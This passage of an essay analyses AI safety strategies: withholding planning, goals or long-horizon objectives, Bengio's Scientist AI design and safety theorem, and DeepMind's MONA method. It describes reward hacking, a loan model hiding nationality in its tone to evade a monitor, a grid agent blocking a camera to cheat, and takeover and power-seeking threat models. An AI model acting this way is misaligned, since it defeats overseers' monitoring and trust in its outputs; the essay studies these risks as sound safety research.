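Suppose the knob is on high and the meat is on the grill. If someone overrides the flame and sets it to low, the meat comes out rare instead of well done, even though the equation relating the flame to how well the meat is cooked hasn't changed. Similarly, intervening on one premise can change the probabilities of later premises. Those probabilities stay the same only if they don't depend on what the intervention changed, and premises 3 to 5 probably do depend on who is building the systems.

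Developers who resist their incentives to deploy APS systems lower the number in use, but the incentives remain, so the number will go back up if they stop resisting. A non-agentic system that is just as useful reduces the incentives themselves.

### Properties that come in degrees

The calculation so far treats a system as either APS or not, but a developer will often reduce a property without eliminating it. How much this helps depends on how the properties combine.

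Suppose someone scores an AI's capability, planning and strategic awareness from 0 to 1, and a developer cuts awareness from 0.9 to 0.1 while the other two stay at 0.9. The scores are invented, and combining them gives an index of danger, not a probability.

| Rule for combining the scores | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply them | 0.73 | 0.08 | 89% |
| Take the lowest | 0.90 | 0.10 | 89% |
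| Take the average | 0.90 | 0.63 | 30% |

The equations for the grill multiply their factors, so with no flame the meat stays raw, however much gas there is. Another rule takes the lowest score, so the weakest property sets the result. Withholding one property works well under both rules.

Withholding one property works poorly if the probability of catastrophe depends on the average of the properties, because one property can then make up for the lack of another. For example, a model that has read thousands of accounts of successful frauds might carry one out by imitation, with very little planning. Withholding planning from that model would reduce the risk less than its developer expected.

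Nobody has validated a rule for combining the properties, as Uuk and colleagues point out, but researchers could at least narrow down the possibilities. They could train models that differ separately in planning and in strategic awareness, give them all the same simulated office job, and count how often each one takes access it doesn't need or interferes with its own shutdown. The rules predict different results when planning rises from 0.1 to 0.9, with capability fixed at 0.9:

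| Rule | Increase in danger if awareness is 0.1 | Increase in danger if awareness is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply | 0.07 | 0.65 |
| Take the lowest | 0 | 0.80 |
| Take the average | 0.27 | 0.27 |

If extra planning ability increases the danger by the same amount whether a model has little strategic awareness or a lot, the properties substitute for one another, and withholding one lowers the probability of catastrophe only a little. If extra planning matters only when awareness is high, withholding one property lowers the probability much more. The first column also distinguishes multiplying the scores from taking the lowest one, but the difference is small and would be hard to detect.

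This test's result depends on the units used for planning and danger, and neither has a natural unit. A product, for instance, becomes a sum on a logarithmic scale. Researchers can avoid much of this difficulty if they can bring one property very close to zero, because the danger should then almost vanish under the first two rules but would still be 0.6 under the average. However, varying one property at a time may be impossible if work on one tends to increase the others, as Aguirre admits. The danger might also follow none of these rules. It could stay low until a property passes some threshold and then rise sharply, in which case results from weak models would be poor evidence about strong ones.

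### How long the withholding lasts

Suppose the withheld property has a 10% chance of returning in any given year, which is another invented figure. The chance that it stays absent for ten years is 0.9 to the tenth power, or 35%, so there is a 65% chance that it returns in that time. It will more likely than not return within seven years, and the chance that it stays absent from 2026 until 2070 is about 1%.

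The number of developers matters in the same way. If ten developers each have a 95% chance of keeping a promise to withhold planning, and they decide independently, the chance that all ten keep it is about 60%.

Developers don't decide independently, and without assuming independence, the chance that all ten keep the promise could be anywhere from 50% to 95%. It would be 95% if they always acted alike, for instance because a published method for adding planning would tempt all of them or none. It would be 50% if no two of them could break the promise together, since the ten 5% chances of breaking it would then add up to 50%. *Generalization and the multiple stage fallacy* makes the related point that when an argument's many claims, at 95% each, multiply to a surprisingly low number, a reader should suspect that the claims aren't independent.

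Real developers watch one another, so their failures would probably cluster, which would put the chance that all ten keep their promises above 60%. But if one developer broke its promise, others would usually break theirs too. A regulator might manage one company that had added planning to its models, but probably not ten in the same month.

The same problem arises between withholding and other safety measures. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four layers of protection against powerful AI: scientific barriers, a ban on research, AI goals that are compatible with human survival, and oversight that catches dangerous systems. AI destroys humanity only if all four fail. If each layer has a 50% chance of working when the ones before it have failed, the probability of destruction is 6.25%. At 10% each, it is about 66%. Withholding could act as a fifth layer,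 and it would halve either figure if it had a 50% chance of working when the other four had failed. That chance may be lower than its overall chance of working, because a race that led companies to cut back on oversight might also lead them to restore a withheld property such as planning.

A constant yearly rate is also a simplification. If the true rate is equally likely to be 0% or 20%, it still averages 10%, but the chance of lasting ten years is 55% instead of 35%. The rate may also rise over time, because a promise by the few companies that can build a strategic planner today may not cover everyone who can build one in 2030. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves roughly every eight months. At that pace, if the leader stopped, a developer with 10% of its computing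 power could catch up in a little over two years, and one with 1% in about four and a half. Carlsmith expects progress to slow during a pause, though AI systems that do AI research could speed it up.

### What a temporary reduction is worth

Withholding a property for only five years can still lower the risk permanently if researchers use the time to make progress on alignment. Suppose their progress lowers the probability of premise 3 from 40% to 30%, and developers then drop all restraint. The probability of catastrophe still falls from 5.1% to 3.9%, although the 30% is again an invented figure. If the researchers learn nothing, the original risk is only postponed by five years.

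Whether this is worth doing depends on the harm the delay causes. Carlsmith compares the yearly fall in AI risk with two background risks that safe superintelligence might remove. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, at about 0.1% a year. On his simple model, delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year. He thinks this is easy to achieve for a few years, though perhaps not for decades.

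In the five-year example, the risk falls by about 0.26 percentage points a year. That is enough to justify the delay for someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term survival, but not for someone who cares only about the lifespans of people alive today. The threshold for each view assumes that the delay postpones all the benefits of advanced AI. Withholding one property sacrifices less, because capable systems without it could still do useful work in medicine or engineering. Carlsmith agrees that there may be many such uses, but suspects the sacrifice would be greater than Aguirre hopes.

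Carlsmith also worries about harms that don't appear in this comparison. An international body strong enough to enforce restraint could abuse its power, and democratic countries that held back could lose ground to authoritarian ones. Background risks might rise during the delay if AI makes biological weapons easier to produce. These harms can outweigh the benefit when the remaining risk from misalignment is small. He criticizes advocates who would keep restraints in place at a risk of 1% or less without asking how fast the risk is falling.

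*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* criticizes Carlsmith's premises for directing attention to avoiding a catastrophe, when the goal should be a state in which one is extremely unlikely. Temporary withholding doesn't produce such a state by itself. Carlsmith likewise treats tool AI as a temporary stage, because permanent restraint would have to be enforced indefinitely, and losing the main benefits of superintelligence forever could also be a catastrophe. Developers who withhold planning therefore need some idea of what must be true before they restore it.

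## Withholding goals and autonomy

A developer building a "non-agentic" system has to decide which properties to leave out. The system might have no goals, meaning that it does not select outputs for their effects. It might have few affordances, so it can do little more than display text. Or it might have little autonomy, because a person has to approve each step. A system can lack any one of these properties and still have the other two.

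### Three meanings of "non-agentic"

A map application finds the fastest route in its road data and displays it. It doesn't choose what to display based on how the driver will react. If most drivers distrusted the first suggestion and took the second, a system with the goal of getting them home quickly would list the fastest route second, but a map application would still list it first. The application also has few affordances, and the driver decides at each turn whether to follow it.

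A trading program that sells a share whenever the price drops by 5% has no more of a goal than a thermostat does. But it can move its owner's money without approval, and thousands of copies could deepen a market crash. A program trained to maximize profit does have a goal, because it selects trades for their results. If its owner has to confirm each trade, the program has less autonomy but the same goal, and it may learn to describe trades in whatever way gets the owner to confirm them.

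An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. It has few affordances, and its users decide what to do with the answers. Whether it has goals depends largely on its training. It may have none if developers train it to match recorded facts, but if they reward it for pleasing users, it may learn to choose answers for their effect on users, which is one explanation for why chatbots flatter people.

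| System | Selects outputs for their effects? | What it can do directly | Who approves its actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map application | No | Display a route | The driver |
| Trading program with a fixed rule | No | Buy and sell | Nobody |
| Trading program trained for profit | Yes | Buy and sell | Nobody, or the owner |
| Oracle trained to match recorded facts | Perhaps not | Display an answer | The user |
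| Oracle trained to please users | Probably | Display an answer | The user |

Carlsmith's argument about power applies to systems that choose plans based on their expected results, so of these three measures, only withholding goals removes the reason to seek power. Withholding affordances or autonomy makes it harder to act on that reason. How much harder depends on the people involved, since an owner who confirms 500 trades a day, for example, isn't really checking them.

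### Tool AI and oracles

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed "tool AI" in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group worried about superintelligent agents. His example was Google Maps. On his account, a tool and an agent can both work out which action would best achieve some aim, but the agent then carries it out, while the tool reports it to a person. The distinction is therefore mainly about autonomy.

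In the same year, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a paper on how to control an oracle. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues describe such work as an attempt to contain a fully formed superintelligence. They would rather train a system that is very unlikely to develop preferences.

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system designed to have intelligence but few affordances and no goal-directedness. Its affordances are few because its only output is the probability that a statement is true. Each question has a single correct probability given the system's data and starting assumptions, so a perfectly trained system could not choose an answer for its effects. Training is supposed to keep the system from having goals. The 2025 paper describes this plan without equations, and the 2026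 paper provides most of the mechanism.

### Recording text as claims

Language models learn by predicting the next word in text that people wrote. People lie, flatter and try to stay alive, so a model that imitates their writing well may imitate those tendencies too. Scientist AI is meant to learn from the same text without imitating it.

The first step, which Bengio and colleagues call contextualization, is to turn each piece of text into a true statement. For example, the Flat Earth Society states in its FAQ that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. Bengio and colleagues would record only that the society stated this, with the date and source. Even "Hello!" becomes usable data as a record that a certain person said it. Everything is recorded this way except direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven results, which enter the data as plain facts.

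The system then has to work out whether each claim is true. Its central component, the Predictor, is a neural network trained to approximate a Bayesian posterior. This is the set of probabilities that a reasoner reaches by starting with initial probabilities for different theories of the world, called a prior, and then shifting probability toward the theories that best explain the data. The target is

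P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n),

where P_0 is the prior, D_n is a dataset of n records, and P_n(y | x) is the probability of the statement y given the context x.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of drugs of a certain kind work. The maker of a new one would announce success 95% of the time if it worked and 80% of the time if it didn't. After the announcement, the probability that the drug works is

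(0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.80) = 0.23.

The announcement raises the probability that the drug works only from 20% to 23%, because the company would probably have made it even if the drug didn't work. A system that had learned to imitate such announcements would output a confident claim that the drug works.

A second trained component, the Explainer, proposes unobserved facts, such as the company's need for investors, that could account for a record. For every recorded claim, it must also propose that the claim is true. Bengio and colleagues expect this to favor explanation over imitation, because a single fact about a drug can account for many separate reports. They present this expectation as an assumption for researchers to test.

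The biggest practical gap is converting text into records. The 2026 paper lists requirements for this step but gives no finished method, and the method would have to handle roughly as much text as language models learn from. A company that wanted this design would also have to train the Predictor from scratch, because existing language models have already learned to imitate people.

### Training that ignores the effects of answers

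Training can also create goals by rewarding a system for the effects of its answers, as when developers reward a chatbot for answers that users approve of. Scientist AI's training therefore has to be consequence-invariant, meaning that it may not reward, penalize or select a Predictor because of the effects of its deployed answers. The Predictor can still learn to forecast those effects, but it never gets a better score for causing them.

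*The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded to build the system, illustrates the problem with the example of a Brazilian soccer player who wants to predict the World Cup. He can predict that Brazil will lose, then play badly to make his prediction come true. If his score depended only on a fixed list of past matches, playing badly would not help him.

The rule also forbids less obvious kinds of feedback. Developers save many versions of a network during training, and the rule bars them from picking the one whose forecasts turn out best in use, because that version could have done best by making the world more predictable. They can still add records of what happened after deployment to the dataset for a later training run, treating them like any other data. A company that abandoned whole designs because their forecasts did badly in use would also be selecting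 by consequences, only more slowly, but the 2026 paper's rule covers the training process and not the company's product decisions.

Formally, consequence invariance is a symmetry condition. Training is consequence-invariant if it would run the same way after swapping possible futures that share the same past and are equally probable under the prior, with the Predictor's answers relabeled to match. A training process that selected for one of these futures would fail this test, because the swap would change which Predictors it favored.

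In one of the paper's examples, a marker moves left or right along a number line, and publishing a forecast that it will move right makes that move more likely. A Predictor could steer the marker to +5 by biasing its forecasts toward "right" whenever the marker was below 5 and toward "left" whenever it was above. A consequence-invariant Predictor can't do this. Left and right are mirror images here, so if it pulls the marker toward +5 on one side of 0, it must pull equally hard toward −5 on the other. It could still steer the marker to 0, which is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this exception and say the strength of the protection depends on how many such symmetries a situation has, which they don't analyze. Their rule applies to the training process, not to every Predictor it produces, since an imperfect Predictor will almost certainly make some lopsided errors.

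### The guardrail and the safety theorem

The Predictor answers every query, and a scaffold around it controls which answers are released. For each answer, the scaffold uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld. If releasing the answer would raise that probability too much, the scaffold withholds it. In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether a certain procedure would make at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would, but also a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the user gets no prediction.

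This guardrail is only as reliable as the Predictor's estimates of harm. A Predictor with a hidden goal could get dangerous answers released by underestimating the harm they would do. The safety theorem in the 2026 paper gives an upper bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of the specified harm above a chosen threshold even with the guardrail in place.

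The theorem sorts Predictors into groups with about the same training error. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, when the networks' weights are still random. Let C be the most that training can multiply that share within any group. Then, at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

In whichever group training has reached, the share of dangerous Predictors is at most C times its starting value, which was at most R. The probability of getting a dangerous Predictor is therefore at most C times R. For example, if R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion. If C were a trillion, the limit would be 100%, and the theorem would guarantee nothing. The safety case depends on C and R being small, which Bengio and colleagues argue but do not prove.

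Their argument about R is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Suppose a Predictor screens a mental-health chatbot's replies. Severe damage to 100 healthy users, each with 100 conversation turns where safety is at stake, would require the Predictor to misjudge all 10,000 turns in the dangerous direction. If 1% of Predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

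Bengio and colleagues stress that this number is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume the errors are independent. A neural network's errors often have a common cause. A Predictor that had learned that flattery is harmless would make the same mistake with every user, so one false belief might cause all 10,000 errors. Bengio and colleagues count such a systematic error as dangerous if it leads to the harm, but they expect it to be rare because it would usually conflict with other things the Predictor has learned. That seems more plausible for an error about chemistry than for one about flattery.

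Their argument about C is that training contains no signal pointing toward harm. Training makes accurate Predictors far more common than they are among random networks, but grouping by training error already accounts for this. The argument depends on whether training favors dangerous Predictors over others that are equally accurate. It could do so by accident, for instance if training reaches networks that plan much more easily than equally accurate networks that don't.

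Researchers could test part of this argument, the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare. They could train many Predictors from different random starting points, group them by training error, and search each group for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none would be weaker evidence because the search might have missed them.

The paper also has a simpler result for the ideal case, in which the Predictor has enough computing power to approach the exact posterior. The system is then safe if honest answers behind the guardrail are safe. That condition still has to be assumed or checked, because many individually acceptable answers could add up to something harmful.

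Both results concern misalignment in the Predictor itself. They leave out:

- people who misuse an honest Predictor
- honest mistakes that come from too little data or computing power
- malicious queries
- agents that somebody builds around the Predictor
- several Predictors that interact

Danger is also defined according to the posterior, so a hazard that the data don't reveal would not count. The exclusion of misuse matters most for the overall risk, because a human could still supply the planning. The guardrail could stop some of these users, as in the toxin example, but it is separate software, and a thief with the Predictor's weights could run them without it.

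### Experiments and implementation

The 2026 paper reports no experiments. LawZero has published an experiment on existing language models, but it doesn't test Scientist AI. Researchers masked part of a model's internal activity, or added noise to it, during one sentence and then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. Some developers use this kind of masking during training, so a model might be able to detect that it is being trained. That would be a problem for anyone who judges a model by its behavior in training.

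In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described the system as still under construction. LawZero now has considerably more money to build it. According to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, the C$300 million will partly pay for the computing power to do the research at scale.

The 2025 paper also has a short-term plan to fine-tune an existing language model to explain what could go wrong with a proposed action, then use it as a guardrail for other AI systems. This would be much easier to build, but the guardrail would keep whatever the language model had learned from imitating people. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one component of a larger safety system, alongside independent verification and operational controls.

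Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for the *80,000 Hours* podcast, reports that Bengio has since extended the design so that the same Predictor could drive a capable agent. He also reports that critics doubt the approach would be so technically solid in practice and think it may arrive too late to matter.

### Answers that change the world

An oracle affects the world through the people who read its answers, whether or not it has goals. This objection is about affordances, and limiting the oracle's output to probabilities only partly addresses it. A user can ask how likely each possible next word is to continue a given text. By asking this repeatedly, the user can rebuild a text generator, including one that writes as a skilled manipulator would. Bengio and colleagues mention this possibility as a sign that their design would keep all of a language model's predictive ability.

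The objection becomes one about goals if the oracle's training rewards long-run accuracy. Bengio and colleagues noted in 2025 that making the world more predictable might be a good strategy for achieving such accuracy. Consequence-invariant training addresses this directly, because the Predictor is scored on a fixed dataset that its answers cannot change.

A harder case is performative prediction, in which a forecast changes the probability of the event it predicts. Suppose a bank has a 2% chance of failing if a trusted oracle publishes a probability below 50%, and a 95% chance if it publishes a higher one, because depositors then rush to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 2% and 95% would both be accurate, so an oracle with a goal could publish whichever served that goal without making an error.

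In the 2026 design, the Predictor treats its own published answer as an intervention, in the sense used earlier for the gas grill. A published forecast q is consistent if

q = Q(y | x, do(published forecast = q)),

where Q is the Predictor's estimate. In other words, q must still be the right forecast after people have reacted to it. If several forecasts meet this condition, the scaffold chooses among them by explicit rules that people can audit, such as picking the one with the lowest risk of harm. For the bank, that would be 2%. The choice still decides whether the bank survives, but the people who write the rules now make it.

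Sometimes no forecast is consistent. Suppose people get vaccinated only if an oracle puts the chance of an epidemic above 50%. The chance is 10% if they get vaccinated and 80% if they don't. The paper suggests publishing the forecast that comes closest to being consistent. Here that would be 50%, and people who trusted it would stay unvaccinated and face an 80% chance of an epidemic. A guardrail might withhold this forecast, but that wouldn't get anyone vaccinated either.

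The 2025 paper suggests asking instead what would happen if nobody ever saw the answer. For the epidemic, this gives 80%, which is a useful warning even though publishing it would make it false. The method fails when the imagined situation contradicts the training data, because the probability is then undefined. Any answer would count as correct, so the oracle could again choose among answers, which the design is supposed to prevent.

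Performative prediction arises even for an oracle that has no goals, so it is a problem about affordances. But it makes a hidden goal more dangerous, because checking the oracle's accuracy would not reveal that goal.

### Goals that arise inside a predictor

Carlsmith's 2021 report warns that planning and strategic awareness could appear as "byproducts of sophistication". A system trained for a task that doesn't look agentic, such as predicting text, might develop internal planning because it helps with the task. This is the most serious objection to Scientist AI, because a hidden planner would reintroduce goals, the main property the design withholds.

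A good predictor almost inevitably does some planning. To predict a chess grandmaster's next move, for example, it has to work out which moves are good. Bengio and colleagues accept that the Predictor will model planning, deception and the pursuit of power, because people do all of these. They argue that predicting an agent is different from being one. The Predictor would be dangerous if it used the same abilities to choose its own answers.

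One reply in the 2025 paper is that a hidden goal makes a theory longer, and the prior favors short theories. Each extra bit of description halves a theory's prior probability, so ten extra bits divide it by 1,024. Planning a takeover would also use computation that the network needs to make accurate predictions.

This is a good argument against a goal that adds nothing useful, but a weaker one against planning that improves predictions. It also concerns the theories that the Predictor weighs, while a hidden goal could be in the network's weights, which come from a training process that only approximates the posterior. The 2026 paper recognizes this difference and relies on the safety theorem to cover the weights, so the argument again depends on C, the factor by which training could make dangerous Predictors more common.

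Another reply is that the Predictor has no memory between questions, so it can't keep track of a scheme. This would make scheming harder, but the weights stay the same between questions, so a goal stored in them would persist. Two copies of the Predictor could act on the same goal without communicating. Bengio and colleagues concede that a hidden agent might work out its situation from the wording of a question, and suggest not mentioning the AI in questions where possible.

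The Explainer provides a further check by putting the reasons for a prediction into words, and the Predictor then judges how probable each reason is. An explanation that didn't support its conclusion would increase the training error. This partly addresses the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get a model to report what it represents internally. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio claimed that such a system might withhold knowledge but wouldn't lie. The 2026 paper is more cautious. It acknowledges that some internal representations might never be put into words, and that a hidden optimizer could give coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety.

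These replies are a reason to expect fewer hidden goals in a Predictor than in a chatbot that developers reward for its effect on users. They can't prove that a very capable Predictor would have none, and nobody can examine one until someone trains it.

### When the best plan is to build an agent

Armstrong argued that if a user asks a tool for the plan most likely to succeed, an honest answer may be to turn the tool into an agent and let it carry out the work itself. An agent can react within seconds and handle thousands of details at once, while a person following written advice can't.

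*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* applies much the same argument to the 2025 proposal. Someone who asked how to cure cancer might receive a list of steps that included building an AI agent to do it. The argument doesn't require the tool to have any goal, because the plan may be the best one by the user's own standard. The objection is therefore about affordances. The tool has few, but its users have many and can hand them over by following its plan.

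Scientist AI has a partial defense, because it estimates probabilities and does not plan unless somebody builds a planner on top of it. The guardrail could also withhold advice on building a dangerous agent if its designers counted that as a harm. But Bengio and colleagues warn that asking the system for action plans could bring back the risks of power-seeking even without a reward. One of the three main uses they list for it is helping researchers find out whether and how they can build a safe superintelligent agent, partly because humanity might need one to defend itself against a rogue system. Some users would therefore ask for the kind of plan that Armstrong worried about.

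*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* also objects that a system can't learn what causes what just by observing. For example, umbrellas and wet streets appear together, and to rule out that umbrellas make streets wet, someone has to take away the umbrellas or already know something about rain. If that is right, withholding affordances would remove much of the system's scientific value, and developers would be tempted to restore the affordances. A reader replied that causes generally come before their effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. The author answered that such a system would only be indexing human knowledge, not doing science.

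A Predictor could learn about cause and effect without running experiments itself, just as a doctor can learn from the published record of a randomized trial that a drug causes weight loss. Still, a system that chooses its own experiments would probably learn faster. Bengio and colleagues propose a separate generator that suggests the experiments likely to reduce uncertainty the most, which people would then carry out.

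This generator has a narrow goal, because it selects its outputs to gain more information. The 2025 paper warns that the generator might tamper with its information sources, and proposes to exclude such tampering from the experiments it can suggest. If a laboratory also let the system run the experiments, the laboratory would restore some of the affordances that the design withholds.

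## Withholding long-horizon planning

Developers could give an agent goals and the means to act on them, but limit how far ahead it plans. An agent that plans for the next hour has less use for power than one that plans for the next decade. This restricts the agent less than withholding goals altogether, so the agent might remain more useful.

### Objective horizon and task horizon

"Long-horizon" can describe either what a system aims at or what it can do. The objective horizon is how far into the future the outcomes lie that a system's objectives concern. The task horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate. Either can be long while the other is short, as in these invented examples:

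| | Short task horizon | Long task horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Short objective horizon | A spam filter | An agent that completes a week of programming, choosing each step only for the score that step will get |
| Long objective horizon | A clumsy trading program that aims at wealth in 30 years but can manage only simple trades | An automated executive that aims at a company's profits over the next decade |

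The argument that planners will seek power depends on how far ahead their objectives extend (the objective horizon). Power usually takes time to acquire and more time to produce benefits, so a system whose objectives end with the current step has little reason to seek it, even if the system can do a week's work. A long task horizon makes a system more able to carry out a takeover without giving it a reason to attempt one.

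Withholding long-horizon planning should therefore mean shortening the objective horizon. Limiting the task horizon would also reduce the risk, but it would limit the capability that customers pay for.

### Discounting and the value of power

Carlsmith argues that long-term objectives are more dangerous than short-term ones because they leave a system time to gain and use power that people are not offering it. They can also justify temporary sacrifices, such as behaving well for months to get deployed. He adds that a system with short-term objectives is more likely to give up power once it has finished using it.

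The effect is easiest to calculate in reinforcement learning, where a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to a high total. A reward k steps in the future is multiplied by γ^k, where γ is a discount factor, usually between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward 10 steps away counts for 35% of its full value, and one 50 steps away for about 0.5%.

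Suppose an agent can take over some extra computers. Doing so costs it 5 units of reward now and brings in 1 extra unit at every later step. The discounted value of the returns is

γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ / (1 − γ),

which is greater than 5 only if γ is greater than 5/6. An agent with γ = 0.8 would leave the computers alone.

If a more capable agent can get 10 units per step out of the same computers, the investment is worthwhile when 10γ / (1 − γ) is greater than 5. The threshold for γ therefore falls to 1/3, and an agent with γ = 0.8 would take the computers. In general, an investment of c units that returns r units per step is worthwhile when γ is greater than c / (c + r).

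A developer could instead use a hard cutoff, counting a fixed number of future steps in full and ignoring the rest. This has the same weakness:

| Return per step | Discount factor above which the investment pays | Future steps that must count, with a hard cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 6 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 1 |

A horizon that is safe for one system may therefore be unsafe for a stronger one. Carlsmith notes that how short a timespan must be to be safe depends on how much a system can do in it. He also mentions that an AI might tamper with how time is measured, for instance by stopping and starting its internal clock.

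Only γ = 0 stays below the threshold for every return, and even that does not stop an agent from gaining and using power within a single step.

### How MONA works

A method from Google DeepMind sets γ to 0 and tries to keep the agent useful anyway. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call it myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. The agent's training is short-sighted, and an overseer, who may be a person or another model, supplies the foresight:

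1. The agent takes one step, such as writing a set of tests for a program.
2. The overseer scores that step. The score includes any immediate reward plus approval, which is the overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later on. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what actually happens next.
3. Training makes the step more or less likely on the basis of this score alone.
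4. The agent takes its next step and gets a separate score, which has no effect on how training treats the first step.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximize r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁ is the reward for the current step. MONA trains the agent to maximize r₁ + a₁, where a₁ is an overseer's approval of that step. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that look useful to the overseer.

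MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high total reward through a strategy its designers would not want, and at least two of the steps work only in combination. Ordinary training can discover such a strategy because the reward at the end also reinforces the preparatory steps. Farquhar and colleagues prove, in a simple causal model, that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It does have an incentive to control its current approval, so it could still gain by misleading the overseer about its current step.

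### Tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, giving both methods the same rewards. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the first step depended on whether the tests were correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. The MONA model scored lower on its own tests but higher on thorough ones that the researchers had kept back. To leave room for improvement, the researchers had told the model at the start to act as a bad programmer, which makes the setting somewhat artificial.

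In the second environment, the same model reviewed loan applications. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten version alone. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

The ordinary model learned to signal nationality through its tone. For two applications that were identical except for nationality, it described the English teacher's finances more doubtfully than the Welsh teacher's, and the monitor did not detect this. When the researchers changed only the nationality labels, the ordinary model's decisions changed but the MONA model's did not. The MONA model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

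This result may not show a model evading a monitor. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that it rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and the model still hid it. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where an agent earns a point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, but an agent that first blocks the camera with a box can score twice. The researchers varied how many future steps the training took into account. Agents with short horizons pushed in one box as intended, while agents with longer ones learned to block the camera. When the researchers made the overseer's foresight less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task at all, but some horizons still gave good performance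 without cheating.

These experiments are small. The two with language models last only two steps each, and the longer one is a toy problem. They show that the method can remove an incentive that ordinary training creates, but they can't show that a capable agent trained this way would have no long-term aims.

### The cost in performance

A MONA agent will almost always earn less measured reward than an ordinary one, because its training doesn't maximize the total. Whether this matters depends on how good the measure is. The programming model lost points it had not deserved, but in other cases MONA would make an agent less skilled. For example, in 2016 AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players and turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who thought it was a blunder would not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues still expect that MONA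 agents could outperform people, since judging a plan is easier than thinking of it.

The overseer can't fix this problem by waiting to see the outcome. When researchers had a frozen model finish each loan application and used the result as approval, the agent learned to influence that model through the tone of its summary, and nationality affected decisions again. Approval is safest, but also most restrictive, when it is based on what the overseer can understand in advance.

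*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), the main follow-up, replaces perfect approval with an approval signal that a developer might actually have. Heath trained two simple classifiers, one to predict intended behavior and one to predict cheating, and used the difference between their outputs as approval. The first two rows below come from data that DeepMind released, and the third is Heath's best run.

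| Training | Cheats | Behaves as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The zero in the last row is not very reassuring, because an agent that fails at nearly everything has few chances to cheat. Heath acknowledges this and notes that he trained for at most about 3,000 steps, compared with about a million in the original. Longer training might make the agent competent or bring the cheating back.

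Farquhar and colleagues advised developers in January 2025 not to use MONA on the systems of the time, which they considered too weak to need it. They also say MONA can't prevent reward hacking within a single step. For example, the programming model could write code that recognizes each test and prints the expected answer. So each step has to be too small to do serious damage, and nobody knows how small that is for a system much more capable than people.

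### The 2024 proposal to ban long-term planners

In 2024 Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell proposed restricting the objective horizon by law in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science*. Their proposal covered long-term planning agents, which are algorithms designed to prefer plans that are expected to serve a goal better over a long time. They argued that a sufficiently capable agent of this kind would have reason to take control of the source of its reward and stop people from interfering. They also argued that testing could not establish that such an agent was safe, because it might recognize the test and behave well until it was over. They therefore proposed that governments forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planners and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

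Developers have since done the opposite, building agents for longer and longer tasks. Cohen and Bengio later proposed Scientist AI, which is meant to have no goals, short-term or long-term.

The proposal correctly targets objectives rather than task length, but this makes it hard to enforce. An inspector can time a task but can't easily tell how far ahead a network's objectives reach. The word "designed" also leaves room for argument. A company that trains a model on month-long projects could say that it only wanted a good worker. A MONA agent would arguably be legal, because its training never rewards it for long-term results, even if the overseer approving its steps has a ten-year plan.

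### Demand for long-term work, and what long training produces

Carlsmith thinks that short-term objectives "might well help" but sees two problems with relying on them. One is that people have long-term objectives and will want AI to run factories, manage experiments and pursue political outcomes. He accepts that systems with short-term objectives could do parts of this work, including drafting long-term plans, while people stay involved. But he expects competition to push toward fuller automation.

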